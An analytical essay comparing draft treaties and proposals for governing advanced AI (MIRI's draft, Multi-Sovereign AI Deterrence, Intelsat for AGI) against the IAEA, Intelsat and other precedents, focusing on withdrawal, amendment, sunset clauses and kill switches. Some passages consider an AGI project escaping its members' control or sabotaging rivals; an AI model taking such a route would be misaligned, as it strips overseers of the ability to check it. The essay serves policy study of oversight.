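IAEA inspectors count centrifuges, take environmental samples and study satellite images. They report to a board of governors, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations, years after the violations. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors wider access, but states can decline to sign it.

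Rost rates the IAEA's accountability as strong and its capacity to correct states as "strained", partly because any state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Someone worried about a permanent authority would welcome that freedom to leave. North Korea left the agency in 1994 and the treaty in 2003. The agency had no power to stop it, but survived and went on inspecting other countries.

Countries can leave the International Atomic Energy Agency more easily than they can change its rules. In 1999 its members voted to enlarge the board from 35 seats to 43, but 25 years later too few governments had ratified the amendment for it to take effect.

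An AI inspectorate could copy the IAEA's legal form but not all of its methods. Inspectors can measure uranium, whereas tests of an AI system can reveal a dangerous ability but, as Rost points out, cannot prove that the system lacks one. Inspectors who only counted chips would avoid this problem. But if members also wanted assurance about what the systems could do, they might keep granting inspectors more access to code, data and staff, and an inspectorate that began with little power could gain a good deal of it.

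### A ban that follows a state out of the treaty

MIRI's draft prohibits any new AI training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A run that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster could break the ban only slowly.

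The agreement has no end date. A government may withdraw on 12 months' notice, on much the same grounds as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But during that time it must move its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to places that the agreement's council approves, or disable them permanently. After leaving, it remains subject to "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These can include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes, and the remaining members promise not to retaliate against whoever carries them out.

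A state that left the organisation would therefore still be bound by the ban on building superintelligence. It would also have to give up the large clusters that ran ordinary AI for its hospitals and banks, even if it had left because it thought the inspectors were biased.

The draft allows an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, to amend the agreement if all its members agree. Other governments can recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but the council need not adopt their proposals. The two governments could therefore rewrite the agreement for everyone, and either could block a change that all other governments wanted.

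The rule that China and the United States must both agree is meant to protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, but it also makes them hard to lift. The paper suggests lifting them once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, agree on methods that work, and have a globally monitored project in which to use them. If China judged that these conditions had been met and the United States didn't, the limits would stay in place. Policy fixity is therefore the most likely form of irreversibility under this design.

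The United States and China would still check each other. Each has its own intelligence service and nuclear weapons, and each could block an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, because the council must approve such inspections by consensus. Nobody could easily make either country surrender its chips if it withdrew. The United States and the Soviet Union also gave their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles an unlimited duration, yet the United States left in 2019 and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it. But the American and Chinese governments would restrain each other only when they wanted different things, and a country such as Malta would find it almost impossible to resist a decision they made together.

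The paper mentions stronger barriers to withdrawal, physical rather than legal, that it leaves out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that would let either country permanently shut down the other's, or every new chip could need regular approval from several countries to keep working.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads control more widely. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states that serve two-year terms. Most decisions need only a majority, and no member has a veto. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to change a technical limit. This makes it much easier to correct a mistaken limit, but also to weaken a necessary one.

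Both drafts also have to account for better algorithms. MIRI's paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, an authority would have to lower its 16-chip limit to less than one chip within three years to keep the same level of ability out of unmonitored hands. The paper proposes restricting research on algorithms instead, and checking compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. This would put thousands of scientists under surveillance rather than owners of home computers. The paper says narrow mandates, transparency and control by several countries would reduce the risk of abuse.

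Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a treaty under which each government would ban superintelligence at home and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build it elsewhere. He thinks this could work because one Taiwanese company makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company makes the machines it needs, and one American company dominates chip design. His essay doesn't specify how long the treaty should last, who could amend it or how a state could leave, so its rules might turn out rigid or flexible. But governments would enforce the treaty themselves and keep their armies, so they would still have the means to resist it. Miotti also warns that cheaper hardware and better algorithms may make monitoring impossible within a few years. If he is right, the ban could become unenforceable while remaining legally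 in force.

### Shared off switches

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would place most advanced chips under an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. The organisation would supervise AI development at a few sites and watch how members used the resulting systems. Its executive would resemble the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, the body that ran the joint coal and steel industries of France, Germany and four neighbours from 1952. A parliament could dismiss the executive, and national governments could overrule it on some matters.

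The organisation could punish a member by cutting off its access to the best models and then to computing power. In the plan's illustration, about 30 per cent of the members could also act against the organisation by switching off the chips remotely. With 50 members, 15 could stop a project, and 36 would have to oppose a shutdown to prevent it. As a last resort, a state with suitable weapons could bomb the data centres, which the organisation would build far from cities for this reason.

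Of the five proposals, this one does the most to preserve outside checks, and the missiles don't depend on the same electronics as the switches. But only a few states could use the missiles, and an attack might start a war. The plan also relies on a forecast that a leading country would need several years after AGI to gain a decisive military advantage. If it gained that advantage sooner, its rivals could be left with weapons that no longer worked.

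A low threshold for stopping work may also make it hard to start again. The plan lets a minority of members impose a pause. If the same minority could refuse to end it, 15 governments out of 50 could keep the work stopped indefinitely.

The organisation's mandate would expand even if nobody amended it. It would have sole control of AI research above a computation limit, which it would lower as algorithms improved. If the limit fell by two thirds each year, a rule that first applied to clusters of 100,000 chips would apply to clusters of two after a decade. Under the plan, the organisation is expected to return computing power to its members and become mainly a monitor once the situation is stable, but there is no date for this.

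### A project with interim terms

The Intelsat for AGI draft treaty calls for definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Forethought's reason for waiting, given in its note on world government, is that designing institutions for a world with AGI is very hard, and people will do it better after more thought and with AGI's help.

Until then, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the eight other founders would share 15 per cent. Countries that agreed not to train advanced models on their own would share 10 per cent, and the project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, which include amending the treaty, deploying a model and limiting the values that developers may train into it, would need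 a two-thirds majority.

The United States could block any of these. It is less clear whether it could pass one alone, because the proposal and its draft treaty differ. The proposal also requires two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree, but the draft treaty omits this requirement. Without it, the United States could amend the treaty with no allies if companies, which may buy equity but get no votes, bought the whole 23 per cent and the count ignored their shares. It would then hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent. Forethought clearly does not intend this, since it wants no country to control superintelligence alone.

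The founders would have physical checks too. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could use a kill switch. If the technology allowed, the project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking one would require the consent of six founders. This protects a stored model better than a running one, because a computer generally has to decrypt a model to use it.

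The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members may withdraw from such a treaty only if they originally meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A founder that left and trained its own advanced models would also lose AI-related trade with the others.

### How Intelsat changed its rules

The proposal takes its name and its interim terms from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts how the United States, which held 60.1 per cent of the votes, quickly secured favourable terms in 1964. Important decisions also needed votes from other members, and the United States promised to renegotiate the terms later. Comsat, a private American company, represented the United States and managed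 the system. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Talks on definitive terms began that year. Under the 1964 agreement, they were meant to take effect by the start of 1970, but the interim terms applied until February 1973, when the definitive terms came into force. The new terms capped any member's share of the votes on the board of governors at 40 per cent and created an assembly in which each state had one vote. Comsat lost its role as manager by the end of the decade. The network continued, however, and Article II of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* commits the organisation to "continue and carry forward on a definitive basis" the system that the members had already built.

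Competitors appeared over the next twenty years, first domestic satellite services, then regional ones, and finally fibre-optic cable. Members had agreed to consult Intelsat before setting up international systems that might harm it, but Intelsat could only make recommendations. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan decided that private American competitors were in the national interest. In 2001 the member governments transferred the satellites to a private company, which the Luxembourg operator SES bought in 2025. A small intergovernmental office remained to check that the company kept serving poor and remote countries.

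The network, the name and a remnant of the original organisation outlasted the original voting rules, management and ownership. The member governments could change the terms throughout, though any amendment needed the approval of at least two thirds of them.

The interim arrangement worked in this case largely because the United States needed its partners. A satellite call from New York to Paris required a ground station in France and the cooperation of the French telephone service. The Cold War also gave the United States a reason to keep its allies satisfied. An AGI project might need foreign chip-making machines at first, but it could do research, earn money and design weapons without cooperation from most of its members.

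Intelsat never had coercive power, but the United States had some because it controlled the rockets. In the early 1970s it agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and German satellite, only if its owners did not use it commercially. European governments responded by developing the Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979. They had years to build an alternative, and Intelsat could not stop them. Countries that objected to an AGI project's terms might have much less time, and the project might be able to sabotage whatever they built.

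### Deadlines for a body stronger than its members

A sunset clause ends an arrangement on a set date unless somebody renews it. Intelsat for AGI only sets a date by which its members must agree on new terms, and the draft doesn't specify what happens if they fail. If the old terms continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States would keep its 52 per cent for as long as it refused to compromise. If the treaty lapsed, half of the data centres would still be in the United States. Neither outcome would take an AI system away from whoever controlled it.

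Even a true sunset clause depends on who has to obey it. The treaty that founded the Coal and Steel Community had a fifty-year term and expired on schedule in July 2002. The member states had kept their armies and their own sources of revenue. They had also spent decades moving the Community's work into other European institutions, so most of the powers the treaty had created outlasted it.

Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's government make laws without parliament for four years. The time limit could end this power only if parliament was still able to refuse a renewal, and by 1937 parliament contained nobody who would oppose him. It renewed the act that year and again in 1939, and in 1943 Hitler extended it by decree.

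An AGI project with a large enough lead could reach a similar position without a dictator. If rapid progress takes months, five years after AGI may be far too late. The five-year period might also start late, because the draft treaty defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. A system might be able to automate AI research and design weapons while plumbers were still cheaper than robots. The project could then be stronger than its members before the five years began, and only the 2045 date would remain.

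Renegotiation is more likely to work if it starts early, while the members still hold something the project needs. Starting with the first large training run, they could require a new vote every six months and supply chips and electricity for only six months at a time. A project planning to escape their control would then have to try while it still depended on them. The members would also have to be willing to vote no. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in November 1979 every year for more than four decades.

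Short time limits suit powers better than prohibitions. A superintelligent system would stop if governments couldn't agree to renew permission to run it, but letting a ban on building one lapse for the same reason could start a race, which is why MIRI's draft has no end date. A treaty could end an authority's power to operate its own AI unless members renewed it, while keeping limits on everyone's training runs until members lifted them. Those limits could still last too long, but the authority enforcing them would need members to keep renewing its power.

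### What governments have agreed so far

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). It is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

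Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The Chinese government called the dialogue an AI dialogue. Axios (September 2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next exchange was due by November. At the United Nations, governments have so far agreed only to meet and talk.

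None of this could give anyone unchallengeable power. The companies can abandon the accord, and neither government has given the other any say over its chips or models. The rules aren't fixed either, because the companies and governments can change their commitments whenever they like. Survival is the only one of the three senses that could apply. Diplomatic channels can last a long time because they cost little and threaten nobody. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 was still operating after the Soviet Union dissolved.

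The dialogue does resemble the first steps of a staged plan in MIRI's paper, which begins with joint declarations, secure lines between officials and limited disclosure of what each side is building. Later the two governments would announce large training runs in advance, then accept limits and test ways of checking them. They could easily abandon any of these steps. Reversal would become much harder at the next stage, when they moved their chips into monitored facilities and agreed that a country that withdrew would have to leave its chips there.
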